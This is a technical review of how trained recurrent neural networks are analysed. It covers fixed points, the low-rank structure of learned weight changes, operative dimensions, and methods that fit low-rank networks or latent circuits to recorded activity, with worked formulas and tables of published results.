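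These results held across 48 combinations of design choices, with three networks for each. In networks whose units could not have negative rates, the motifs corresponded to clusters of units. Tanh networks had similar groupings, but along directions that mixed the units, so silencing one cluster of units at a time would not isolate the groupings.

An account based on fixed points can predict which tasks will suffer from damage to the network and which will be easy to learn, without describing individual weights. However, the analyst must choose the relevant fixed point from a set that can range from several to hundreds. Driscoll and colleagues also caution that fixed points may not capture tasks with complex output patterns or continuously changing inputs.

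### From a fixed point back to the weights

In *Remapping in a recurrent neural network model of navigation and context inference*, Low, Giocomo and Williams (2023) trained a network of 248 units to track its position on a circular course while remembering which of two contexts it was in. They found 988 approximate fixed points. About 60% lay on two rings, one for each context, and the others formed an unstable boundary between the rings. This description fits the activity well, but it is based on 988 Jacobians, one for each fixed point, which together contain about 61 million entries, about a thousand times as many as the connectivity matrix.

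In the network equation used here, all the Jacobians come from the same weights and differ only in the gains. If r and l are the right and left eigenvectors for an eigenvalue λ, scaled so that their scalar product is 1, then

```
λ = −1 + Σ_ij l_i J_ij φ′(x_j) r_j
```

For 1,000 units, the sum has a million terms. If the gains stay the same, a small change ε in J_ij changes the eigenvalue λ by l_i φ′(x_j) r_j ε, so one can rank the weights by their effect on λ. However, the ranking applies to only one fixed point and does not reveal a common structure among the weights.

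The Jacobian A at a fixed point x* can also predict how that point will move after a small change δJ in the connectivity. To first order, the shift is −A⁻¹ δJ φ(x*). This formula fails when A has a zero eigenvalue, as on an exact line attractor or at the moment when fixed points appear or vanish. It also can't predict new fixed points elsewhere. When Sussillo and Barak added random noise to the weights of their averaging network, they had to run the search again. The sheet of slow points was still in roughly the same place, but activity on it drifted faster, and a new fixed point had appeared away from it.

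In a rank-one network, the sum of a million terms reduces to a single average:

```
λ = −1 + (1/N) Σ_i n_i φ′(x_i) m_i
```

The other N − 1 eigenvalues are exactly −1. The right eigenvector for λ is the output vector m, and the left eigenvector is the selection vector n with each entry multiplied by that unit's gain. This ties the eigenvectors to the connections, which the account of Mante and colleagues does not do. In the earlier two-population network for the same task, the cue changes the gains applied to the two halves of n, so the left eigenvector's overlap with signal A is 0.9 in one context and 0.1 in the other.

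The latent equation also shows fixed points that a local analysis would miss. In Beiran and colleagues' rank-one network with population overlaps of −10 and 4.5, the Jacobian at zero has one eigenvalue of −3.75 and the rest at −1. These eigenvalues don't indicate that the network has a memory, and a search that started only from weak activity would probably find just the fixed point at zero. A plot of the latent equation shows all five fixed points, and the same equation gives how strong the overlap must be for the two outer stable states to exist.

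At higher rank, a numerical search of the latent equations could still miss some fixed points, but the equations would show how each term depends on the vectors that make up the weights.

The fixed-point method applies to a much wider range of networks than the low-rank reduction. It places no constraint on training and does not require a large network or Gaussian-distributed weights. It needs only the activity's update rule and the derivatives of that rule, so it also works on networks with a gate for each unit, to which the low-rank reduction does not apply. Driscoll and colleagues found shared motifs in gated networks too. For an ordinary full-rank network, fixed points can provide a first description of the dynamics, which researchers can then try to explain by isolating the relevant weights or fitting a low-rank model.

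### Small networks without a full explanation

Even very small networks can be hard to explain, and the rank of a network's connectivity is not the only source of difficulty. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) published AlgZoo (2026), a collection of tiny trained networks, as test cases. Its main examples are recurrent networks that read a list of numbers and report the position of the second largest. Their units output zero for negative input and pass positive input unchanged.

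| Units | Length of list | Parameters | Accuracy | Explanation so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 10 | 99.99% | Full |
| 4 | 3 | 32 | 98.5% | More or less full |
| 16 | 10 | 432 | 95.3% | Partial |

ARC requires an explanation to estimate the network's accuracy by reasoning from its weights, without running it on sample lists. To test whether the explanation is complete, ARC adds the surprise, in bits, of every fact about the weights that the argument had to check to any surprise that remains in the actual accuracy. The explanation is complete if the total is no greater than the number of bits of optimisation used to select the network. This rule penalises an argument that merely lists what the network does in every case.

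In the smallest network, the researchers divided the input pairs into regions where the output is linear in the two inputs. Checking the signs and sizes of weights took 14 bits, and finding the larger of two coefficients in each of four regions took 4. In two other regions the coefficients had to be almost exactly equal, which added about 22 bits. The researchers considered the total of 40 bits plausible for the amount of optimisation in training. A practical but less demanding test is whether the estimate is as accurate as random sampling for the same amount of computation.

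The 432-parameter network has not passed either test. The researchers worked out roughly what five of its 16 units compute, such as the largest number so far with one position left out. Most of the other 11 units have denser connections. The researchers also built a network by hand that reached 99% accuracy, but they could not match most of the trained units to those in their design. One reader of the post later found a simple formula that explained 99.2% of the variance in four units' activity, but only partly understood how the weights produced that activity.

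A fixed-point search is poorly suited to this network because the network receives a new number at every step, so its input never stays constant for long. The same standard would also be hard to meet for networks that fixed points describe well. For the context-dependent task, it would require estimating from the weights how often the network chooses correctly.

The AlgZoo post does not discuss the rank of the weight matrices. A comment below it mentions an "effective rank" of about 2, but this describes differences between the network's final states, which are activity rather than weights. The 432-parameter network is evidence that having few units does not make a network easy to explain, but it does not show whether a low-rank version would be easier.

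## Where the low-rank structure lies in a trained network

A fixed-point analysis describes the dynamics of a full-rank network but does not separate the weights that matter from the rest. Comparing the weights before and after training can help. Researchers usually start with a random, full-rank matrix J_0, and gradient descent adds a change ΔJ to produce the final matrix J = J_0 + ΔJ. On simple tasks, ΔJ has approximately low rank, but adding it to J_0 hardly changes the rank. If J_0 has rank 256 and ΔJ has rank 6, J has a rank of at least 250, and almost always 256.

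### What training adds

In *The interplay between randomness and structure during learning in RNNs*, Schuessler, Mastrogiuseppe and colleagues (2020) trained networks of 256 tanh units on three tasks: remembering the sign of the last pulse on each of two channels, choosing between two signals according to context, and comparing two pulses separated by a delay. Training could change every weight. The entries of J_0 were independent Gaussian numbers with strength g, like the random part in the earlier theory.

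The first networks started without recurrent connections (g = 0). Truncating ΔJ, the weight change from training, brought their error to zero at rank 2 for the memory task, 4 for the context task and 6 for the comparison task. In networks with random starting weights J_0, which were kept whole while ΔJ was truncated, the error dropped below 5% of its initial value at a rank between 2 and 10 for all three tasks. This rank rose with g for the memory task and changed less for the other two.

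The trained networks also depended on the particular J_0 they started from. Shuffling the entries of J_0 while leaving ΔJ unchanged made performance collapse unless g was very small. One therefore cannot replace J_0 with a new random draw, as one can when the low-rank part is independent of it.

### Why gradient descent adds so few terms

Schuessler and colleagues explained these results with a linear network that receives a constant input and has to bring its output z to a target ẑ by the end of a long trial. With input vector I and readout vector w, both of length one, the final output is

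```
z = wᵀ G I,   where G = (1 − J)⁻¹ = 1 + J + J² + …
```

Here 1 is the identity matrix. The series adds up the routes from input to readout, starting with the direct one and continuing with one pass through the recurrent connections, two passes and so on. Each small step of gradient descent changes J in proportion to

```
(ẑ − z) (Gᵀw) (G I)ᵀ
```

This is a single outer product, even when J has full rank. Its selection vector, GI, is the pattern of activity that the input produces. Its output vector, Gᵀw, is the direction in which a change in activity most affects the readout. The step therefore strengthens the connection from GI to Gᵀw.

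As J changes, so does G, so later steps can add terms in new directions. If g is zero, these directions are combinations of w and I, so ΔJ has rank at most two. A random start makes many more directions available, but the terms in them grow too late to matter. The first singular value of ΔJ grows in proportion to the training time, and the second grows with the cube of that time. For g = 0.6 and a target of 0.5, the formulas give values of about 0.29 and 0.01 around the time learning finishes.

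The same calculation shows why the random start speeds up learning. On average, G multiplies the squared length of a vector by β = 1/(1 − g²). This makes each training step β times as large and a change of a given size β times as effective at moving the output. To first order, the random start therefore multiplies the training time by (1 − g²)² and the size of the final change by 1 − g². With g = 0.6, training takes 41% as long and the final change is 64% as large.

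These savings depend on the match between ΔJ and J_0. Shuffling J_0 after training removes the amplification, which reduces the output to 41% of its target and brings the error back up to 35% of its initial value. The predictions for training time and the size of ΔJ agreed well with simulations, but the prediction for shuffling was only roughly right, especially for a large target. In the three nonlinear tasks, learning also became faster as g increased, until g was large enough to make the networks chaotic.

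The argument extends to nonlinear networks with changing inputs. In *Low Tensor Rank Learning of Neural Dynamics*, Pellegrino, Cayco-Gajic and Chadwick (2023) write the gradient as a sum over time of outer products between the firing rates and the adjoint, a vector containing the sensitivity of the final error to each unit's current. Collecting each vector over time gives a matrix of rates and a matrix of adjoints. They prove that the r-th singular value of the gradient is at most the r-th singular value of the rate matrix times the largest singular value of the adjoint matrix, and that the same holds with the two matrices exchanged. If the rates have only three strong dimensions, the gradient has at most three strong singular values. In simulations, the singular values of both matrices fell roughly exponentially, even in a chaotic full-rank network.

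This theorem limits the rank of a single step, but many steps in different directions could still add up to a high-rank change. For linear networks, Pellegrino and colleagues prove a limit that holds throughout training. If the initial weight matrix has rank R and the network has m inputs and d outputs, the matrix never exceeds rank 2R + m + d, provided the activity starts in the span of the output and input vectors. With no initial connections, one input and one output, the limit is two, as in the calculation above. With a full-rank start, the limit is greater than N, the highest rank the matrix can have, so it adds no constraint. The evidence that the total change has low rank in full-rank nonlinear networks therefore comes mainly from experiments.

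One of these experiments used a network that pushed a simulated hand towards targets. Learning to reach changed the weights by a matrix of rank three. The researchers then added a sideways force for 100 trials and removed it for another 100. Two fixed rank-one terms, whose strengths varied from trial to trial, accounted for the weight changes over these 200 trials. These two terms lay in different directions from the three learned first.

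### Why the final weights can hide the change

Finding ΔJ by subtraction requires a copy of the starting weights. Without it, the natural approach is to look for unusually large singular values in J, which misses any learned term too weak to produce one.

Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi (2011), in *The singular values and vectors of low rank perturbations*, calculated what happens to the singular values of a large random matrix when someone adds an independent low-rank matrix. For a square matrix of independent weights with strength g, the singular values fill the range from 0 to 2g. An added rank-one term of size θ produces a separate singular value only if θ is greater than g, and this value is θ + g²/θ. The formulas give the following values for g = 0.6:

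| Size of the added term | Largest singular value of the sum | Squared overlap of its singular vectors with the added ones |
|---|---|---|
| 0.32 | 1.20 | 0% |
| 0.60 | 1.20 | 0% |
| 0.80 | 1.25 | 44% |
| 1.20 | 1.50 | 75% |
| 2.00 | 2.18 | 91% |

The row for 0.32 corresponds to the linear network with a target of 0.5, since the first-order theory gives a change of size 0.5 × 0.64. This change moves the output to its target, but the largest singular value of J stays at 1.20, and the corresponding singular vectors do not reflect what the network learned. In a network of 1,024 units, the change accounts for about 0.03% of the sum of the squared weights. Subtracting J_0 leaves a matrix with a single substantial singular value.

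The theorem requires the change to be independent of J_0, but a learned change is not. In the linear network, this dependence does not shift the threshold, at least to first order and for large N, because the learned vectors are still not preferentially aligned with the singular vectors of J_0 that have the largest singular values. This is not guaranteed when a nonlinear network is trained.

The eigenvalues of J do not show this change either, because the input and readout vectors are unrelated and so the learned term has an eigenvalue of zero to first order. Tasks that require memory generally need new slow dynamics, and the resulting change in the eigenvalues may be easier to see.

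Schuessler and colleagues found a partly hidden weight change in a larger network, a two-layer LSTM with 256 units per layer that classified film reviews as positive or negative. Only the first few singular values of the final matrix differed visibly from those of the initial one. When they kept the initial weights and truncated only the changes to rank 10, the network reached full accuracy. When they truncated the final weight matrices instead, they needed more than half of the full rank to come close to that accuracy. Truncating the final matrix can fail here because it discards weak learned terms or random connections that those terms rely on.

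### Operative dimensions

Krause and colleagues looked for the important part of J without using the starting weights. They noticed that restoring a singular value sometimes made a truncated version of their integration network worse. With 60 singular values, the network made both choices correctly in a given context, but with 61 it made the same choice on every trial. The two versions had nearly the same dynamics, except in a small region that the activity crosses at the start of a trial. The small difference there sent the activity to the wrong side, and nothing later corrected it.

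They therefore ranked directions by their effect on the dynamics along the paths that the activity takes. To test a direction a, a vector of length one, they removed it from the columns of J and measured how far the next state moved:

```
Ĵ  = J − a aᵀ J
Δf = | x(t + dt) − x̂(t + dt) |
```

Here x̂ is the network's next state when Ĵ replaces J. At each of more than 100 states along the average trajectories, they found the direction with the largest Δf, then the best direction perpendicular to it, and so on. They multiplied each direction by its Δf and collected the results from all the states in one matrix, whose left singular vectors are the operative dimensions.

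For the network equation used here, the two next states differ by (dt/τ) a aᵀ J φ(x), so Δf is largest when a points along the recurrent input J φ(x) and zero when a is perpendicular to it. The operative dimensions are therefore the main directions of the recurrent input that the network receives during the task.

Operative dimensions can differ from the leading singular vectors, as a network of two units shows. Suppose each unit connects only to itself, the first with weight 10 and the second with weight 1, and only the second unit is ever active. The first unit's connection accounts for 99% of the squared weights, so truncation to rank one would keep it and delete the second unit's connection. But the recurrent input always lies along the second unit, so that direction is the only operative dimension.

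Krause and colleagues also defined operative dimensions for the rows of J. Column dimensions restrict where the recurrent input can point, like output vectors, and row dimensions restrict which patterns of firing rates have an effect, like selection vectors. They rebuilt the weight matrix from the first few dimensions of either kind and applied the same performance criterion as in their truncation test:

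| Task | Singular values needed (example network) | Operative column dimensions | Operative row dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context-dependent integration | 88 | 15 | 27 |
| Sine waves | 86 | 29 | 41 |

The rebuilt networks matched the originals' output and followed nearly the same trajectories. Using only the first few operative dimensions often made performance worse, because these dimensions mainly support the dynamics late in a trial and cannot sustain the earlier dynamics.

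The operative dimensions were only weakly aligned with the directions that contain most of the weights' variance. In a network of 100 units, 15 directions chosen regardless of the weights' size would contain about 15% of that variance. Most of the variation among the weights in these matrices therefore has little bearing on the task.

This result is consistent with the shuffling experiment, in which the random starting weights were essential. The rebuilt matrix keeps the effect of the whole of J, including J_0, on the recurrent input along the chosen directions. It drops only the parts of J_0 that push the activity in other directions, whereas shuffling also destroys the useful parts.

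A matrix rebuilt from 15 column dimensions has rank 15, so the exact reduction from the low-rank theory gives 15 latent variables. That is far fewer than 100 equations but still too many to draw. A network trained at rank one on a similar task needs only one latent variable.

Computing the dimensions separately for different parts of the task can show more specifically how the network solves it. Krause and colleagues found that the dimensions for the two contexts were only weakly aligned, and a network rebuilt from the dimensions for one context performed poorly in the other. Dimensions computed from trials with one choice worked fairly well on trials with the other choice. The network used different parts of its connectivity to integrate the two signals, but largely the same part for positive and negative evidence. Inspecting the weights or the contributions of single units had not revealed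 this division.

The method depends on where one samples the activity. Dimensions computed at random states, or at too few states along the trajectories, worked much worse. Average trajectories can also pass through regions that no single trial visits. The rebuilt matrix may fail after a perturbation, like any matrix that matches J only on the observed activity. The number of dimensions also depends on the task, and it increased when Krause and colleagues trained networks to produce more sine waves at once, up to five.

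### Starting weights, architecture and output weights

The rank of the starting matrix affects how much training changes a network. In *How connectivity structure shapes rich and lazy learning in neural circuits*, Liu, Baratin and colleagues (2024) truncated random starting matrices to different ranks and rescaled them to the same overall size. Networks with low-rank starts changed their weights and internal representations more (rich learning) than those with high-rank starts (lazy learning). The pattern held for three decision and memory tasks and for recognising handwritten digits presented as a sequence.

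Liu and colleagues explain this with a simpler feedforward network. A random low-rank matrix covers only a few directions, and in a high-dimensional space these are almost certain to be nearly perpendicular to the direction the task requires, so the network has to change a lot to learn the task. If the initial low-rank matrix is already aligned with that direction, learning can be lazy. These experiments measured the size of the change rather than its rank, so they do not show that rich learning adds more terms. However, a larger change should be easier to detect in the final weights, particularly when it is not added to a full-rank random matrix.

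A network's architecture can reduce the rank of its final weights. In *Divisive Normalization Shapes Low-Rank Slow Manifolds for Continuous Working Memory*, Gu, Su and colleagues (2026) built a network in which a pool of inhibitory units divides the input to each excitatory unit, as happens in many cortical circuits. They trained it to track an angle from a velocity signal, then counted how many singular values were needed to account for 99% of the sum of their squares. With 256 units, the count was 35 to 38, compared with 240 to 244 for LSTM and gated recurrent unit (GRU) networks.

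They attribute the difference to how division scales the gradient, which weakens updates for highly active units. When they replaced division with subtraction, the count was higher but still grew more slowly than the number of units, so division cannot explain the whole gap. Other design features, such as positive weights, may contribute. Even the low count is higher than the task requires. When Gu and colleagues restricted a 128-unit version to ranks between 8 and 32, training reduced the count to about 4, compared with about 23 in the unrestricted version. These figures describe the final weights and do not directly measure the rank of the learned change.

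The size of the output weights affects which part of the activity produces the output. A readout z = wᵀx can be written as z = ρ |w| |x|, where ρ measures how closely the activity x points along the readout vector w. The task fixes z, and stable dynamics prevent the activity from becoming very small, so large output weights require a small ρ.

In *Aligned and oblique dynamics in recurrent neural networks*, Schuessler, Mastrogiuseppe and colleagues (2023) compared networks with small and large output weights on a task in which two outputs had to rotate clockwise or anticlockwise. With small output weights, the two highest-variance dimensions of the activity reproduced the output almost perfectly (R² = 0.99). With large output weights, they reproduced almost none of it (R² = 0.005), and a good fit needed eight dimensions. The total activity was about equally low-dimensional in both networks,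 with 90% of the variance in four dimensions in one network and five in the other. In the network with large output weights, activity in the top two dimensions rotated in the same direction in both conditions, although the outputs rotated in opposite directions.

Across five tasks, large output weights consistently led to this second regime, which Schuessler and colleagues call oblique. Separately trained oblique networks also differed more from one another, because the output constrained their main activity less. These results suggest that ranking directions by the size of the recurrent input, as operative dimensions do, can miss activity that matters for the output, since that activity may be among the smallest. They do not establish that oblique networks learn changes of higher rank.

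### Four quantities that are easy to confuse

A statement that a trained network is "low-dimensional" can refer to any of four numbers. For context-dependent decisions, Krause and colleagues' networks and the 2020 networks of Schuessler and colleagues give these values:

| Quantity | What it counts | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Rank of the weights | Independent columns of J | 100 in a network of 100 units |
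| Rank of the learned change | Terms of ΔJ needed for the task, with J_0 kept | 2 to 10 in a network of 256 units |
| Functionally relevant dimensions | Directions of J needed for the task | 15 for columns, 27 for rows |
| Dimension of the activity | Directions that contain a set share of the variance | Fewer than 10 for 95%, with 100 units |

The rank of the learned change can be lower than the number of dimensions that matter for the network's function, because the effect of a learned term also depends on the random connections around it. In the linear network, training adds one term, but the input reaches it through many paths in the random connections J_0, and deleting those paths would spoil the output.

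The number of operative column dimensions cannot exceed the exact dimension of the firing rates at the sampled states, because J maps d independent rate patterns to at most d independent inputs. However, it can exceed the number of dimensions that contain 95% of the variance, as it does in the integration networks, because the remaining 5% may include activity needed for the task.

The dimension of the activity also depends on whether one measures currents or firing rates. In *High-dimensional neuronal activity from low-dimensional latent dynamics*, Schmutz, Haydaroğlu and colleagues (2025) constructed a rank-two network of units arranged on a ring, each either fully on or fully off. Two latent variables describe its dynamics exactly, and the currents lie in a plane. The firing rates fill many more dimensions because each unit switches at a different point in the cycle. By their formula,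 the two dimensions with the most variance account for 81% of the total variance of the rates, and it takes about 40 dimensions to reach 99%.

They also recorded from tens of thousands of neurons in mouse visual cortex and fitted a model that passes a few latent variables through a nonlinearity in each neuron. The model accounted well for high-dimensional activity during drifting stripes and without a stimulus, but responses to natural images needed many latent variables. High-dimensional firing is therefore compatible with low-rank connectivity, although a good fit with few latent variables does not show that the connectivity is low-rank.

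## Fitting a low-rank network to a full-rank network's activity

Another approach is to train a low-rank network to reproduce the full-rank network's activity, then analyse the low-rank network instead. Valente and colleagues turned this idea into a method called LINT (Low-rank Inference from Neural Trajectories). Unlike truncation, LINT searches for a low-rank matrix that acts like the full-rank matrix J on the activity the original network produces.

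### How LINT works

LINT starts from the activity of the original network over many trials of its task. The fitted network has one unit for each recorded unit and receives the same inputs. Gradient descent adjusts its output, selection and input vectors to reduce the error

```
L = Σ_c Σ_i Σ_t [ φ(x_i(t)) − φ(x̂_i(t)) ]²
```

Here x_i is the current of unit i in the original network, x̂_i is the current of the matching unit in the fitted network, and the sums run over trial conditions c, units i and time steps t. The error does not include the original weights or the correct answers to the task. The investigator fits networks of rank one, two, three and so on, and keeps the smallest rank beyond which the match barely improves.

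The latent equations and populations then follow from the fitted vectors, as in any low-rank network. Each fitted unit corresponds to one unit in the original network, so the fit also predicts the effect of silencing particular units in the original.

Valente and colleagues first tried LINT on networks whose connectivity they knew. They trained low-rank networks of 512 units on four tasks, recorded them, and fitted new networks of the same rank to the recordings:

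| Task | Rank | Correlation of effective connectivity | Correlation of weights | Match of activity (R²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptual decision | 1 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.97 |
| Context-dependent decision | 1 | 0.99 | 0.57 | 0.91 |
| Working memory | 2 | 0.93 | 0.43 | 0.96 |
| Delayed match-to-sample | 2 | 0.63 | 0.39 | 0.98 |

The individual weights matched only moderately, as expected, because many matrices can produce the same activity. The effective connectivity, which leaves out the parts of the selection vectors perpendicular to all the output and input vectors, matched closely on three tasks. On the match-to-sample task, the fit was the best of all the tasks for activity but the worst for effective connectivity. The trials in this task may leave more of the connectivity undetermined, or this definition of effective connectivity, which is not exact for tanh units, may suit that network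 poorly. Either way, an R² of 0.98 for the activity did not guarantee that the fit had found the right connections.

### Fitting compared with truncation

Valente and colleagues then applied LINT to full-rank networks that performed two of the tasks with 100% accuracy. A rank-one network reproduced the activity for the context-dependent decision task, and a rank-two network did so for match-to-sample. These are also the smallest ranks at which networks trained under a rank constraint can perform the two tasks. Higher ranks barely improved the fit. The fitted networks also performed the tasks when given the original readout weights, although they had not been trained to produce the output.

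Truncating the original matrix worked much less well. For the context-dependent task, the truncated network needed rank 4 or 5 to match the activity about as closely, and a much higher rank under some other training settings.

A network with two stored states shows how fitting can succeed where truncation fails. Suppose a tanh network of any rank settles, without input, at either x* or −x*. A rank-one network with output vector x* and selection vector c x* has the same two states if c satisfies

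```
(c/N) Σ_i x*_i tanh(x*_i) = 1
```

Both states are also stable in the fitted rank-one network. In the earlier example with perpendicular vectors, the memory depended on a path from m through the random connections to n, which truncation can cut. The fitted network has no such path, but it keeps the memory because its own two vectors overlap directly.

Both tasks are well suited to low-dimensional solutions, so Valente and colleagues also tried a harder one. In the K-back task, a network receives a series of pulses, each 1 or −1, and outputs the K-th most recent. It has to store K signs, which can form 2^K combinations. The rank that LINT selected grew only linearly with K, so the number of latent equations stays manageable as K increases.

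LINT also worked when the researchers recorded only a random subset of the units. With all the units available, full-rank fits matched the activity slightly better than rank-one fits. With fewer units, the rank-one fits held up better, and they still performed well with 1% of the original units. This is probably because a rank-one fit has far fewer numbers to determine. For 100 recorded units, it has to determine two vectors containing 200 numbers in total, while a full-rank fit has to determine 10,000 recurrent weights.

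### Testing the fitted mechanism on the original

In the rank-one fit for the context-dependent task, clustering the entries of the vectors revealed two populations with strong input from the context cues. The cues changed the gains of the two populations in opposite directions, the same mechanism found in networks trained at low rank. The original network's context weights did not separate these populations, but the gains of the same units in that network changed with context in the same way.

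They then silenced each population in turn. In the fitted network, silencing one population impaired decisions in one context but not the other. Silencing the same units in the full-rank network had the same effect. The fit therefore identified two functional groups that inspecting the full-rank network's context weights would have missed, and correctly predicted each group's role.

### Latent circuits

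Langdon and Engel (2025), in *Latent circuit inference from heterogeneous neural responses during cognitive tasks*, fit a small circuit instead of a low-rank network with as many units as the original. Their model is

```
y     = Q x
dx/dt = −x + f( w x + w_in u )
z     = w_out x
```

The vector y contains the activity of the N original units, and x contains the activity of n circuit nodes. The N × n matrix Q determines how strongly each node contributes to each unit. Its columns are perpendicular unit vectors. The function f leaves positive values unchanged and sets negative ones to zero. The fit minimises the error in both the activity y and the task output z, whereas LINT uses only the activity.

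The circuit's weights w have a simple relation to the weights W of the large network, which obeys the same kind of equation. Where all the units are active, f has no effect and both equations are linear. Substituting y = Qx into the large network's equation then gives

```
−Qx + WQx + W_in u = Q( −x + w x + w_in u )
```

Multiplying both sides by Qᵀ and using QᵀQ = 1 leaves QᵀWQx + QᵀW_in u = w x + w_in u. If this holds for enough different values of x and u, the matrices themselves must match, so

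```
QᵀWQ = w
```

In practice the relation is approximate, because the fit is not perfect and the states and inputs in a task cover few directions.

W can satisfy the relation without having low rank. Langdon and Engel's main example has 50 units and eight nodes, so W has 2,500 entries. When W is written in coordinates whose first eight axes are the columns of Q, w specifies 64 of these entries. Another 336 must be near zero so that activity in the eight-dimensional subspace stays there. The other 2,100 can take any values because they act only on activity outside the subspace.

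The network had learned the context-dependent task with motion and colour signals. The fitted circuit's eight nodes represented the two contexts, two directions of motion, two colours and two choices. The circuit accounted for 96% of the variance in the network's activity on test data. Each context node inhibited the nodes for the feature that was irrelevant in that context. This resembles the gain mechanism, since inhibition that silences a unit of this type also reduces its gain to zero. Langdon and Engel also found the rotating left eigenvector of Mante and colleagues in their networks, and they regard it as a local linear description of the inhibition.

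They tested the circuit on the large network. The matrix QᵀWQ had a correlation of 0.89 with the fitted w, although the fit had not used W. They then changed specific circuit connections in the large network. To change the connection from node j to node i, they added a multiple of q_i q_jᵀ to W, where q_i is the i-th column of Q. This rank-one term has output vector q_i and selection vector q_j. Weakening the inhibition from the motion-context node to the colour nodes made the large network sensitive to colour when it should have judged motion. Weakening the connection from the red node to the right-choice node reduced the number of rightward choices in the colour context. The small circuit had predicted both effects.

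The fit includes the task output, so a fitted circuit might perform the task without reflecting how the large network does it. As a control, Langdon and Engel shuffled the recorded responses between trials. Circuits fitted to the shuffled responses still performed the task, but their connections varied more than those of circuits fitted to the real responses.

They also trained 200 networks on the task, fitted 100 circuits to each and kept the ten best. The best circuits for each network were nearly identical, with an average correlation of 0.98, and the variance between networks was about four times the variance within them. The circuits formed three clusters, all of which used inhibition. A circuit fitted a network's activity significantly worse when the two came from different clusters, so the activity contained information about the circuit beyond what the task required.

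### Two accounts of the same neurons

Both groups also fitted the prefrontal recordings of Mante and colleagues, using 727 neurons from one monkey and 574 from the other. Valente and colleagues found that a rank-one network reproduced the cleaned and averaged activity in conditions left out of the fit, with an R² of 0.66 for the first monkey and 0.57 for the second. A minority of neurons had large weights, and silencing the rest (570 in the first fit and 389 in the second) did not significantly affect the network's performance. The weights did not form the two populations found in the artificial network.

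Langdon and Engel's circuit reached R² values of 0.88 and 0.76, but only for the part of the activity inside its subspace, which contained 11% and 7% of the total variance. The two sets of figures are therefore not comparable.

The fits also give different results for the irrelevant signal. Mante and colleagues had used a correlation-based method and found the signal largely unsuppressed, and LINT's axes closely matched the axes from that method. The irrelevant signal was significantly weaker along the latent circuit's axes. When Langdon and Engel removed the recurrent connections from their model, the fit produced different axes, along which the signal was less suppressed.

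The form of each model partly determines this result. In a low-rank network, the coordinate along a signal's input vector is a smoothed copy of that input, so context cannot suppress it, whereas a latent circuit allows suppression because one node can inhibit another. Error trials provide some independent evidence for the inhibitory account. As it predicts, when the two features called for opposite choices, the irrelevant signal was less suppressed on trials where the monkeys chose wrongly.

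When Langdon and Engel stimulated the artificial network along the circuit's motion axis, its choices shifted. Equally strong stimulation along the axis of a linear decoder for motion had little effect, even though activity along that axis accurately represented motion. Nobody has run this test on the monkeys' neurons, so it is still unclear from the recordings which account is right.

### Later fitting methods

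The dynamics that LINT fits contain no noise. In *Inferring stochastic low-rank recurrent neural networks from neural data*, Pals, Sağtekin and colleagues (2024) fit models in which noise acts on the latent variables. Their method follows many candidate latent trajectories at once, moves each forward by a noisy step, and gives more weight to those that agree with the next recorded activity. On a one-minute recording of brain waves from 64 electrodes, a model with three latent variables reproduced the recording's statistics as well as an earlier noiseless model with 16. The number of latent variables that seems necessary to model a recording therefore depends partly on how much of the activity the model can treat as noise.

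Pals and colleagues also found a way to locate every fixed point of a low-rank network whose units have piecewise-linear responses. Each unit divides the space of latent variables into a region where it is active and one where it is silent. With 512 such units and rank two, the dividing lines create at most 131,329 regions, compared with 2^512 possible combinations of active and silent units. The dynamics are linear within each region, so solving a linear equation for each one finds every fixed point.

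*A Factorized Low-Rank RNN Framework for Uncovering Independent Neural Latent Dynamics* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) addresses the problem that recordings do not determine the individual latent axes. Its method divides the latent variables into groups, each with its own low-rank part of the connectivity, and penalises statistical dependence between the groups. In a test on simulated data from two independent three-variable systems, all the methods reproduced the activity about equally well, with an R² near 0.85. The remaining dependence between groups was about 0.13 with the penalty and 0.86 in an ordinary low-rank fit, compared with 0.1 in the true system. However, the method assumes that the groups are independent, which could hide the mechanism of a task such as match-to-sample, where two latent variables have to interact.

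*JEDI* (Jamkhandi, Korojy and colleagues, 2026) uses a second network to generate different recurrent weights for each trial or context. Low-rank weights transferred between related conditions better than full-rank ones, but the comparison favoured low-rank weights because the simulated network that produced the data itself had rank five. JEDI also recovered the approximate ring of fixed points in a network trained to remember a direction.

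Another experiment by Jamkhandi and colleagues shows a risk of letting the weights vary. They drove a simulated network with sine waves of different frequencies, and the eigenvalues of the fitted weights spread further along the imaginary axis as the frequency rose. The rhythm came from the input, and the simulated network's recurrent weights were the same at every frequency, so the fit reproduced the rhythm by changing connections that had not changed in the original. They nonetheless treat the result as a successful recovery of the dynamics.

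### When a good fit has the wrong mechanism

Qian, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2024) show in *Partial observation can induce mechanistic mismatches in data-constrained models of neural dynamics* that the same problem can arise when the input is known and the model's weights are fixed. They simulated two networks that add up an input over time. The first was a line attractor, in which one pattern of activity excites itself just enough to cancel its own decay. The second was a feedforward chain, in which each pattern excites later ones and none excites itself. A chain of D patterns can hold a signal for roughly D time constants.

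They recorded 5% of the units in each network and fitted a linear model with five latent variables. Both fits matched the recorded activity very well, and both looked like line attractors. A common line attractor score is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio between the two longest time constants, and earlier studies took values above 1 as evidence of a line attractor. Both fits scored above 6, so the longest time constant was more than 64 times the next. However, the chain was not a line attractor. A model with five latent variables is too short to hold the signal by passing it along a chain, so it can hold it only through strong self-excitation.

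Qian and colleagues also derived what a fit will find in a linear network driven by private noise. If B is the true connectivity matrix, S is the covariance of the activity and P selects the recorded units, then a long recording gives the fitted matrix

```
B̂ = P B S Pᵀ ( P S Pᵀ )⁻¹
```

apart from a small term that penalises large weights. When the recording includes every unit, B̂ equals B. When B is symmetric, partial recording does not create false attractors. It can do so when one pattern drives another without receiving anything back.

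A rank-one network can have this property. Take B = 20 a bᵀ, where a and b are perpendicular vectors of length one. Activity along b drives activity along a, but nothing returns, so every eigenvalue of B is zero. For a large network and a random sample of its units, the formula gives these results:

| Units recorded | Largest eigenvalue of the fitted matrix | Longest fitted time constant |
|---|---|---|
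| 100% | 0 | 1.0 τ |
| 50% | 0.66 | 2.9 τ |
| 20% | 0.86 | 7.4 τ |
| 5% | 0.88 | 8.6 τ |

The activity along b is no stronger than the noise in other directions, so a small sample of units measures it poorly. The activity along a is strong and correlates with the activity along b, so the fit uses past activity along a as a substitute. This makes the activity along a appear to sustain itself. Restricting the fit to low rank would not help here, because the fitted matrix already has rank one. In nonlinear low-rank networks, Qian and colleagues report that fitting to a partial recording can produce stable fixed points and limit cycles that the original network lacks.

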